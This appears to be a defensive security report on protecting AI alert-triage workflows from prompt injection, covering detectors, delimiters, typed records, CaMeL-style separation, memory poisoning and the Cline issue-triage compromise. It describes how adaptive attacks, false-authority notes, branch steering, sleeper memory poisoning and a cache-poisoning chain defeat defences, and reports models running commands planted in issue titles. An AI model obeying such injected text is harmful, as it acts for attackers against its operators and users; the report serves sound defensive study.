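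An attacker may not need to know about a defence to defeat it. MELON runs the model twice, once on the real task and once with a harmless request to summarise the retrieved data. If the same tool call appears both times, MELON attributes it to the data. A search for attack text designed without knowledge of this method still succeeded 76% of the time, by finding text that happened to trigger the call only in the real run. Designing the search with that knowledge raised the rate to 95%.

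### Delimiters

Delimiters are tags or other markers that show the model where untrusted text starts and ends. They add a few tokens to the prompt. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, they lowered the success rate of false-authority attacks on labels from 68% to 15%, but made no difference to structural imitation on the same task.

Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, which uses special markers to distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a required step before the user's task, so repeating the user's request did not conflict with the attack.

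A marker generated at random for each run is harder to copy than a fixed one and adds almost no overhead. It should reduce exact imitation, but it can't help with text that falsely claims authority, because that text stays inside its field.

### Scrubbing

A scrubber deletes or replaces phrases that look like instructions to a model. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, it reduced the success rate of imitation in summaries from 75% to 27%, a larger improvement than tags alone produced. But false authority succeeded slightly more often on labels and responses with the scrubber than without it.

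Keyword matching can fail even on obvious text. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) describes a prototype that passed Windows security alerts through a deterministic filter before a model read them. The filter looked for structural anomalies and known signatures, and caught 3 of 20 injections. Eight of the 20 were direct overrides, the most recognisable kind, and at least five of those got through. David C advises caution about any defence of this type, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

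Scrubbing can also destroy evidence. An instruction in a web request that is addressed to a triage model is a strong sign that someone is targeting the company, and deleting it makes the request look less suspicious. A researcher who reports a prompt injection flaw through the public form may have to include the phrases the scrubber removes. The workflow should keep the original outside the model's prompt and record what it removed, and it should not close the item automatically.

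### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. It gives each piece of text a score, and the operator chooses the score at which the workflow blocks or flags the text. Companies like them because they can add a classifier without changing the main model.

Shah ran the 32 hostile records through several prompt-injection detectors. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected one, Google's Model Armor detected none, and an open classifier from Protect AI detected one but also flagged a harmless record. Amazon's service didn't inspect tool results, so it never checked this text. The sample is small, but a detector that catches much more than 16% of such records would be unlikely to catch only one of 32.

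All the classifiers caught the same instructions when Shah removed the surrounding log format. The timestamps, service names and error messages apparently made the text look like a record of normal operations. A vendor's detection rate for isolated prompts may therefore be nearly meaningless for a SOC.

Adaptive attackers can also evade detectors. Attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office policy, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of legitimate messages.

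False alarms are expensive when real injections are rare. Suppose the company receives 10,000 alerts a day, and 10 contain injected instructions. A classifier that catches 60% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would produce:

10 × 60% = 6 correct flags

9,990 × 1% ≈ 100 false flags

About 94% of its flags would be wrong, and four injections would still reach the model unmarked. Emails may be even harder, because an ordinary phishing message is full of instructions to its human reader.

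A classifier can still stop careless attackers, and Nasr and colleagues consider it a useful but limited part of a wider defence. The safest way to use one in triage is to let a flag raise an item's priority or prevent automatic closure, and to ignore the absence of a flag. Flagged items should also go through the grouping and queue limits for failed items. Otherwise an attacker could put an obvious override in thousands of harmless requests and overwhelm analysts with correct detections.

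### Fixed output labels

The workflow can require the model to choose from a short list of labels or prepared sentences, with ordinary code rejecting anything else. This protects the people and programs that read the result, because the model can't copy a harmful command into a ticket or leak a passage from the logs in its answer. The drawback is that an analyst gets no explanation of an unusual case.

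Limiting a model to fixed labels doesn't stop an attacker from influencing which label it chooses. An attacker who wants an alert suppressed needs only the label "benign", which is on the list. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, false claims of authority changed about 40 of 120 labels with fixed output, compared with 18 with tags alone, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the workflow restricts the answer too late, after the model has read the claim of approval. The model then has to choose between a few labels, and because it defers to the supposed administrator, it chooses "benign" more often. A free answer leaves room for a mixed response, for instance that the traffic looks like an attack although a note claims approval. This explanation is plausible but untested. Their description of the setting also includes the label "suspicious", so the model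 wasn't always choosing between two extremes.

Fixed labels are still worth using because they limit what the model can output. The list of labels should include "uncertain", and code should send every item with that label to an analyst.

### Warnings to the model

A warning can label some text as untrusted, as the tagged prompts did, or instruct an agent not to act on what it finds. In LogJack, the second kind cut attempts to run the exact injected command from 52.5% to zero for GPT-4o and from 53.8% to 1.9% for Gemini. It also stopped every model from attempting dangerous commands on harmless records. Even with this warning, Llama still tried the injected command in 30% of hostile trials.

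An agent that follows the warning won't fix anything, so the company loses automatic repairs. A company willing to give up those repairs can instead remove the agent's command tool, which provides the same protection with any model and doesn't rely on the model to follow the warning.

An operator can tell an agent not to run commands, but no equally simple warning works for triage verdicts, because a triage model has to reach a conclusion. Even if it is told to ignore instructions in the data, it still has to classify "approved by the security team" as an instruction or a relevant fact.

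### How far better models help

Much of the evidence above comes from older models, and newer ones have improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. On 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

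The way OpenAI trained Astra is a good reason to think these gains are real. Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection. One defence trained this way let through 2% of attacks in its original test and 96% under adaptive search. They drew on earlier work with image models, where training helped only if it kept generating new attacks against the model as it improved. OpenAI trained Astra with an automated attacker, which is much closer to that approach.

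The scores are difficult to compare, however. Anthropic's chart, quoted by Schneier on Security, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 20.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, while OpenAI's own card gives 27.0%. The chart also shows the smaller GPT-5.6 models as less robust than Sol. But the smaller models did better in OpenAI's internal tests, for which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports failure rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. A buyer looking for the most robust model would therefore choose differently depending on the test.

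Results on direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, can make a model look even safer. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of these attempts, according to TechRepublic, but a triage workflow mostly faces indirect attacks, in which the instructions are hidden in the data the model reads.

Neither of OpenAI's tests fully matched the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues call for. The 1,810 Gray Swan attacks came from competitions held earlier in 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. The internal evaluation used an automated attacker, but one from the same programme that OpenAI used in training. These results therefore can't rule out that a new attacker who studied Astra for a month would do better.

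For triage, the larger gap is that Gray Swan's scenarios only measure whether hidden text can push an agent into harmful actions, such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. An attacker can get an alert suppressed without any such action. A model could refuse every order to delete a file and still accept a false note that an administrator had approved a scan. GPT-4o mini showed a very similar weakness, rejecting every direct override on labels but falling for false authority 68% of the time. Astra and Opus 5 may well be better at this too, but a low rate of harmful actions doesn't establish it.

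Robustness also depends on which model a company runs. High alert volumes favour small, cheap models, and private logs may have to stay on the company's own machines, as they did with the university's assistant. Price and size don't reliably indicate robustness, even among models from the same developer. In LogJack, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 never tried the exact injected command, while the larger Opus 4.6 tried it in 8.8% of trials.

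Choosing a more robust model is still one of the easiest improvements, and it would help the example company most with forwarded emails. A phisher gets one chance for each message that an employee reports, and every attempt risks alerting someone. Through the firewall route, an attacker can automate so many retries that even a model with a failure rate as low as Astra's 0.21% would probably not protect the company for long.

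## Separating the model that reads from the part that acts

An attacker who can retry with little effort will eventually find text that fools the model, so the workflow has to stay safe even when the model is fooled. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with harmful side effects on the system or its surroundings.

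Separation assumes that any outsider's text might be hostile and gives the model that reads it no way to act. However an attacker words the text, that model can't block a domain, because it has no tool for doing so. Injection detection relies instead on a classifier to judge whether each piece of text is hostile, and one misjudgement can let an attack through.

Separating reading from acting makes the system less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their designs rules out some tasks. The approach suits triage better than a personal assistant's work because a SOC can list in advance most of the actions it wants.

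### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick way to spot a dangerous design. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

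The example company's naive workflow has all three. It must keep the first because it has to read hostile text. It could drop the second by showing the model only the reported item, or the third by having the model only write a report for an analyst, as the university's assistant did. Meta also allows an agent to change which of the three it has during a session. For example, it could browse the internet first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

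The rule has a serious gap for triage. Meta says it doesn't cover "lower consequence outcomes" of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. In a SOC, a false response may be all an attacker needs to suppress an alert. A designer may also treat labelling as mere advice and forget that other software acts on the label, so the agent can change something even without a containment tool.

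### Six ways to divide the work

The company still has to assess its alerts after breaking up the combination the rule identifies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for doing this, and the last column of the table applies them to triage.

| Pattern | How data moves | What hostile data can still change | Possible use in triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless the request itself is hostile | An analyst asks for a standard search in ordinary language |
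| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before any untrusted data arrives, and code runs the list | The contents of a planned call | Routine enrichment for a known type of alert |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted value, and code or another model combines the values | The value for that one item | Sorting a batch of log entries or reports |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans, and a model without tools reads | The values that the reading model returns | An investigation that an analyst starts |
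| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | The values that the program handles | A longer investigation with known steps |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the original request from the prompt once the model has turned it into a query | The query | Drafting a reply to someone who filed a report |

Plan-then-execute can leave the protection partial. Suppose the plan is to search the logs for a visitor's address and then open a ticket. A hostile log entry can't add a third step that isolates a server, but it can change what the ticket says.

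Map-reduce defeats instructions split across log entries because each entry gets its own prompt. Separate prompts would hide patterns that span entries, but combining the results can recover some of them. For example, if each model returns an account name and whether the login failed, ordinary code can count the accounts and detect one visitor trying a password on fifty of them.

The paper discusses ten applications, none of them in a SOC, and describes the trade-offs without measuring them. It recommends combining patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

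### A privileged model and a quarantined model

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced a design with three components. A privileged model takes trusted requests and has access to tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tool access. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes data between the two models.

If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as `$VAR1` and returns only that name, so the privileged model can direct the remaining steps without seeing the email's text. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, and the quarantined model writes one. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and displays it to the user.

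Willison allows one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then verify that the answer is one of them and pass it on. Triage depends on this exception because, without any information about the contents of alerts, a workflow would have to treat them all alike.

The guarantee holds only if the request is trustworthy and the controller never passes raw text to the privileged model. An automatic triage run has no user, so the company's standing instructions serve as the request. Willison worried more about the second condition. He called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and one mistake that leaks text to the privileged model would waste the whole effort.

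### CaMeL and the origin of each value

Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model doesn't protect the values used in its plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates this with an example from Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model looks for the address in the notes. If an attacker has added their own address there, the model may return that one, and the planned step "send the document" then sends it to the attacker.

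DeepMind's CaMeL system adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, using only the trusted request. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Any value calculated from untrusted data also gets an untrusted tag. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection can only alter the value of a variable, and the interpreter checks the tagged values against a policy at each tool call. In Bob's case, the policy might let the message go to a known address and require the user's approval for any other.

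*SPA* (2026) points out that when each tool has its own policy, the protection depends on every policy being correct and complete. DeepMind's paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain these policies, and that people who get too many approval requests may start approving everything.

Tags that follow only data can also miss information that the program's choices reveal. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a program that sends an outsider 1 if the quarantined model answers one way and 0 if it answers the other. Both numbers were in the program from the start, so neither has an untrusted or private tag, yet the outsider learns the answer. The example company would make the same mistake if its public form automatically replied "closed" or "under review", because an attacker could use the replies to practise attacks. Detailed refusals can also leak information.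 In the same analysis, an attacker who sees a blocked request's arguments may learn private data, but seeing only the blocked tool's name is harmless.

A fixed program must be written to handle whatever the tools might find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate ordinary desktop software. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 conditional branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on simpler office tasks. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Triage tools are more predictable than a desktop, so the loss may be smaller, but an investigation can still branch in many directions.

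### Labels that limit later actions

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a Microsoft system called FIDES that plans one step at a time. Every piece of data has two labels, one for who could have written it and one for who may read it. When the system combines data, it combines the labels as follows:

possible writers of xy = writers of x ∪ writers of y

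permitted readers of xy = readers of x ∩ readers of y

The example company's provenance labels already satisfy the first rule because they stay with the data through every rewrite. The second rule prevents a summary of a private log from going to anyone who couldn't read that log.

Before each tool call, a policy check examines the labels. A typical policy refuses any consequential call that untrusted data has influenced. Under this policy, a single untrusted search result in a simple agent's prompt would block every consequential call for the rest of the run. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, as in the dual-LLM pattern. The planner can then pass along a value without reading it, and the company can require that a message's recipient come from trusted data while allowing its body to be untrusted.

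FIDES can also take a value's type into account. Unlike a sentence, an untrusted yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planner read and act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, with GPT-4o as the model. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent without policy checks, 21 against FIDES with its checks off, and none with them on. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each arrangement completed when nobody attacked it. The last column is a simple average of the other four.

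| Arrangement | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Adding security therefore lowered performance by about 34 percentage points. Some of that loss reflects the model's difficulty with variables. With OpenAI's o1, the travel figure rose from 41% to 68%, and a current model would probably do better still. Other failures were intended by the design, such as the one on a banking task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

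The zero also needs careful interpretation, because AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, which Costa and colleagues rejected after inspecting them. They rejected such cases for reasons that included the attack changing some text without changing the agent's actions. That is reasonable for an office assistant, but in triage the changed text could be the verdict.

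Later work tries to recover the lost usefulness. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) has the planner prefer steps that comply with the policy, so that people approve fewer exceptions. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that rearranging how several agents communicate helps only up to a point. In *Twin Agent* (2026), by Hu, Jacob and colleagues, one agent reads untrusted data and sends short hints about the next action to a second agent that can act. They report that this design prevented injection and completed more tasks than unprotected agents on two benchmarks. The hints still come from an agent that has read hostile text, so a triage workflow would need strict limits on what they could request.

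### Typed records

The example company needs a reading model that can pass information about each item to the rest of the workflow without passing on the item's text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows only four types of value through: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a fixed list. It also limits the length of any list of values, since a long series of numbers could encode a message.

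Jacob and colleagues tested an agent that fixes software bugs described in public reports, a task close to triage. A quarantined model reads the report and returns the type of bug, the likely difficulty, and the suspect places in the code. It identifies each file by its number in a list that a program made beforehand, so no text from the report reaches the model that edits the software. The researchers measured no successful injections against this agent or two others that shop and schedule meetings.

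For an email that an employee reports, the example company could use this record:

```
category:      phishing | malware | fraud | spam | harmless | uncertain
asks_for:      password | payment | file | reply | nothing
impersonates:  colleague | partner | public brand | nobody
suspicion:     whole number from 0 to 10
indicators:    up to 10 entries, each with
                   value:  a link or address, copied exactly
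                   field:  sender | subject | body | attachment name
```

The first four fields allow 6 × 5 × 4 × 11 = 1,320 combinations, or a little over 10 bits of information. However cleverly an attacker writes the email, those fields can only hold one of these combinations, all of which the company has considered in advance.

Indicators are harder to restrict because they are text. Code should check that each one appears, character for character, in the field that the model named. This catches invented addresses. It also catches cases where the model corrects a misspelt imitation of a partner's domain, which could otherwise lead the workflow to block the partner.

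An exact copy can still be hostile, since a web address can hold a whole sentence of instructions. Only ordinary code should handle the indicators, and no model with tools should read them. The company could also number the links beforehand and have the model return only the numbers, as the bug-fixing agent does with files.

### The rebuilt workflow

The model that fills in the record, called the reader here, has no tools and sees only the reported email. Code handles everything after that:

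```
on_reported_email(snapshot):
    found  = extract_indicators(snapshot)     # ordinary code
    record = parse_strictly(reader(snapshot)) # failure: human queue

    for item in record.indicators:
        if (item.value, item.field) not in found:
            send_to_human_queue(snapshot, "indicator not in original")
            stop

    playbook = policy_check(route = "mailbox", record)
    run(playbook, found, account = "triage-mailbox")
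```

The policy check is a short table that people can read and test:

| Record | Playbook |
|---|---|
| Phishing, malware or fraud | Look up every link, label the email, open a ticket that proposes blocks |
| Spam that asks for nothing | Label the email as spam |
| Harmless, asks for nothing, suspicion of 2 or less | Look up every link, then apply the company's evidence rules for a harmless label |
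| Anything else, including contradictory answers | Send the email to the human queue |

An email falls into the last row if the reader calls it harmless but it asks for a password. That row catches honest mistakes and careless attacks, but a skilled attacker can try to influence all the fields at once.

The playbook receives `found`, the list of links that code extracted, instead of the reader's selection. If the selection determined which links were checked, an attacker could keep a link from being checked just by getting the reader to omit it. The workflow can still use the selection to put the most suspicious links at the top of the ticket.

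### One hostile email in both versions

Suppose an employee reports an email that links to a false login page. Hidden text addressed to the triage model describes that page as the company's own test site and names a business partner's genuine domain as the source of the attack. The text also includes a request to search the company's logs and include the results in a "supporting" lookup. Suppose, too, that the model treats all of this as true.

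| Hostile text | Naive workflow | Rebuilt workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The request for a log search | The agent searches the logs and sends private data to an outside service | The reader can't search, and the record has no field for such a request |
| The accusation against the partner | The agent blocks the partner's domain and orders stop | The reader lists the domain, and the playbook opens a ticket that proposes a block |
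| The excuse for the login page | The agent tells the employee that the page is safe | The reader leaves the page out, but code looks it up and lists it in the ticket anyway |

The attacker fooled the model equally well in both versions. In the rebuilt version, an analyst receives a ticket with a bad suggestion and a complete list of links. The partner's domain passed the copy check because it was in the email, so the analyst still has to decide whether to block it.

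The other two routes work the same way with different records. A firewall alert's record might contain the type of attack, whether it appears to have succeeded, and the part of the request that supports this. A vulnerability report's record might contain the product, the type of flaw and the claimed severity. The vulnerability route's only playbook opens a ticket in the same queue, whatever the record contains.

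### What an attacker can still influence

Separation protects least against suppression, because an attacker can still use the input to argue for a permitted label, as Pandey and Bhujang's tests did with false claims of authority. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading input from the attacks they defend against because it doesn't change the model's task.

Foerster and colleagues call a related attack branch steering. Their planning model writes every branch of the program before it sees the screen, so an attacker can't add a step. But the attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. When the agent runs the program's existing step for dismissing cookie notices, it ends up on a hostile website. The researchers considered two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model. They built an attack aimed at the weakness of each.

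For triage, the best response is to make each branch depend on something the attacker can't write. The firewall's record that the server returned 40 megabytes is better evidence than anything in the visitor's request. Several independent reports can also help, as in Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, which scores each product review separately and takes the median so that one hostile review has little effect. The same method would work if twelve employees each described an incident in their own words, but it fails if one outsider wrote all twelve reports.

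The second weakness is free text. Analysts want a written explanation, but any explanation the reading model writes could contain an instruction for the next model that opens the ticket. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an injection that starts in a database and crosses from one agent to another. The danger grows as companies connect more agents, because the reading model's designer may not know that a coding agent will later process the ticket.

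The company can build most of the explanation from the record, using prepared sentences such as "The email impersonates a partner and asks for a password." If analysts need more, the ticket can show the text the reading model wrote as plain text, with links and images disabled and a label that marks it as outside content and keeps it out of other models' prompts. Someone will eventually paste that text into a chatbot anyway, so the chatbot should have no tools that could do harm.

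A fixed playbook also can't follow evidence that nobody expected. It can repeat the lookups that led the university's assistant to an infected computer and its owner, if someone has programmed them. But if the owner's name matched an unusual login from the week before, the playbook wouldn't run a further lookup unless someone had planned for that match.

### Stored notes and memory

Many workflows save notes from one run for use in later ones. A note might record that an address belongs to an approved scanner, so the next run doesn't investigate it again. If hostile text influenced the first run, the note carries that influence into a run that never receives the original text.

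Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied this attack on assistants that remember facts about their users, and called it sleeper memory poisoning. An attacker hides text in a document, and an assistant that reads it stores a false memory, which affects a later conversation. The attacker needs no access to the memory store and doesn't take part in that conversation.

The study measured each stage separately on six models. For the first stage, the researchers used 700 combinations of document and false memory to test whether the assistant would store what the attacker wanted. When the model managed its own memory, attempts to store false memories meant to change an agent's actions succeeded 91.5% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 6.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then placed false memories among genuine ones and started new tasks, half of them related to the false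 memory.

| Stage, for agents carrying out tasks | Related task | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| The system retrieves the false memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| The agent acts on it after retrieval | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| The whole attack succeeds, including storage | 3–66% | 0–5% |

The ranges cover the six models. The last row is the fairest estimate of overall risk, because the middle row leaves out every attack that failed at an earlier stage.

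These were personal assistants, so the rates don't carry over to a SOC. But the difference between the columns is a problem for triage, because a triage workflow deliberately retrieves notes about the same address, rule or server, so the later task is nearly always related. An attacker can also create the match by sending a harmless request that plants the note, then a real attack from the same address.

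Warnings to the model gave uneven protection. One optimised set of instructions cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false memories about user preferences and behaviour from 95% to 6.2%. An attack adapted to those instructions raised the rate to 64.6%.

The company should treat its own notes as untrusted input:

- Each note keeps the provenance labels of everything the run had read when it wrote the note.
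- Runs save typed records, and any free text stays out of later prompts.
- Only an analyst can add an exception such as "approved scanner", through a separate list that no model can write to. Each exception has an expiry date.
- Each note includes the number of the run that wrote it, so the company can find and remove everything that a hostile item influenced.

The last measure must also cover notes based on other notes. If run 12 used a note from run 7, and run 7 is later found to have read a hostile report, the company needs to review both runs. An analyst who copies a model's summary into the exceptions list defeats all four measures, so the form for adding exceptions should require evidence from the original logs.

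### Fixed workflows and free agents

An agent that chooses its own steps can investigate in ways its designers didn't foresee, which matters most for new kinds of attack. A fixed workflow will miss some of those attacks or send them to a person, but the company can list and test everything it might do. The measured losses in usefulness come from office work and desktop software, where users ask for almost anything. Triage would also lose some usefulness, though not necessarily the same amount.

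The company can recover some flexibility by letting the reading model choose its next lookup. After each result, the model picks one of, for example, five read-only searches or stops, and code fills in the search terms from verified indicators. With at most four searches, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 possible sequences. Hostile text can steer the model into the wrong sequence and waste a few searches, but none of the sequences changes the company's systems. Searches that send indicators to an outside service need more care because the choice of search can itself reveal information.

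This menu would have been enough for the infected computer at the university, but not for the image named "Reverse(1)", where an analyst had to suggest looking at the traffic in a different way. In such cases, an analyst can start an agent that isn't limited to the menu. It can read internal logs but can't change anything or contact external systems. Its findings go to the analyst who started it, and the policy check never uses them to select a playbook.

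Most alerts in a SOC are familiar. They gain little from open-ended investigation and give an attacker the most chances to retry, so they should go through the fixed workflow first. The agent that chooses its own steps is worth its risks on the few remaining items, where a person is already reading the evidence.

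## Limiting tools, credentials and shared resources

The separation between the reading model and the playbooks can fail. A programmer may pass raw email text to the wrong model, or an attacker may use an attachment to exploit a flaw in the code that unpacks it. The attacker can then reach whatever the run's account can reach, so the company should give that account as little access as possible.

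### Two principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists design principles that security engineers still use. One of them, least privilege, gives every program and user only the permissions needed for the job. Its main benefit, according to the paper, is limiting the damage from an accident or error. Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) reprints the passage. Least privilege doesn't require predicting how a program will go wrong, so it suits a model that strangers can mislead in many ways.

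Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in. A user complains when a missing permission makes a task fail, but if someone forgets to add a dangerous operation to a list of forbidden ones, nobody may notice until an attacker uses it.

To find the most harm a successful injection could do, the designer works outwards from the run's account:

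1. List everything the account can read, change or send data to.
2. For each thing it can change, list the programs and people that later rely on it.
3. Add everything that those programs and people can change, and repeat until the list stops growing.

Many permission reviews stop after the first step. The triage workflow for Cline, a coding tool, would have looked fairly safe at that point.

### How Cline's triage workflow reached its releases

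Developers install Cline as a code editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that had a model triage each new issue on the project's public GitHub page. The workflow used the open-access setting of claude-code-action, so anyone with a GitHub account could start a run. It put the issue's title directly into the prompt, and the model could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

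In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, Saoud Rizwan (2026) notes that the workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the code and edit issues but not change the code. The only secret it could access directly was a key to Anthropic's model service.

The workflow could also write to a cache, a store of downloaded packages that later jobs can reuse. On GitHub, all workflows on a project's main branch can access the same cache, even if they don't use it. The triage workflow couldn't overwrite existing packages, but GitHub discards old entries when the cache gets too large, and an attacker could then store altered packages in their place. A month before Cline added the workflow, GitHub had started discarding entries immediately instead of once a day, which made this attack much easier. A platform can therefore expand what a workflow can affect without the company changing any settings.

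Cline's nightly job, which published test versions, loaded packages from that cache and held tokens for three software registries. These tokens could also publish production versions. Two of the registries tie a token to a publisher and the third, npm, ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and npm package for both kinds of release. The full path was:

```
public issue
  -> triage run
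  -> shared cache
  -> nightly release job
  -> publication tokens
  -> production releases
  -> developers' computers
```

### Thirty-nine days without a fix

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes how he found this path and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up three times by email and direct message but got no reply beyond a ticket number. After he published the flaw on 9 February, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

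Cline replaced the tokens for the two extension registries but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page didn't show the exposed one. On 10 February, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and the next day Cline replied that it had revoked every token.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. It was available for about eight hours. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads, though some may have been automated or repeated.

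The new version contained the same program as the previous one, plus an instruction to install OpenClaw, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a popular self-hosted AI agent. Rizwan considers the impact low because OpenClaw is legitimate software. But whoever published the new version could have used the same token to distribute malware.

Cline had told Khan that production releases required a maintainer's approval. That requirement applied to Cline's own release process, which anyone with the token could bypass by publishing directly to npm.

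### What Khan tested and what the intruder did

Khan tested the first step in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own key. In every attempt, the model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran a command planted through an issue title. He worked out the remaining steps from Cline's configuration and from other projects where he had used the same cache technique.

He also found unusual failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool he had published, so someone had probably tampered with the cache. He considered the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but said the actual route was unclear.

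Rizwan's post-mortem confirms that the intruder used the exposed npm token, but doesn't establish who stole it or how. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. That is the most likely explanation, but neither first-hand account proves it.

One change at any of several points would have broken the path that Khan described or stopped the later release:

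| Weakness | Change that would have removed it | Cline's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could start a run | Let only people with write access start one | Removed the workflow |
| The model could run commands | Allow only file reading and a few operations on issues | Will limit future automation to read-only work without a shell |
| Triage and release jobs shared a cache | Load nothing from a cache in a job that holds publication tokens | Made this change |
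| Nightly tokens could publish production versions | Use a separate publisher and package for nightly versions | Not among its announced changes |
| A stolen token stayed valid | Issue a temporary credential for each release | Made this change for npm |
| Khan's report went unanswered | Have someone monitor security reports | Began setting up a formal process |
| Staff deleted the wrong token | Test that the registry refuses the exposed token | Now checks the credential itself |

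Some of these changes offer only partial protection. Temporary credentials leave no permanent token to steal, because the npm registry accepts a release once GitHub confirms which workflow is publishing it. But altered packages loaded from a cache would run inside that workflow and could publish a release before the credential expired. Separate nightly packages would protect most users, but not those who install them.

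Revoking the exposed npm token is the one change that would certainly have prevented the release on 17 February, however the intruder got it.

Other projects had similar problems. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Novee Security presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI running in the companies' own GitHub repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that the companies shipped similar default configurations to customers, so customers could inherit the same flaws.

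### GhostJacking and permission to change settings

In Cline's case, an attacker needed several steps to get from triage to a release. In Tenet's GhostJacking demonstration, a blocked web request planted text in a firewall log, and the agent already had permission to make the harmful change.

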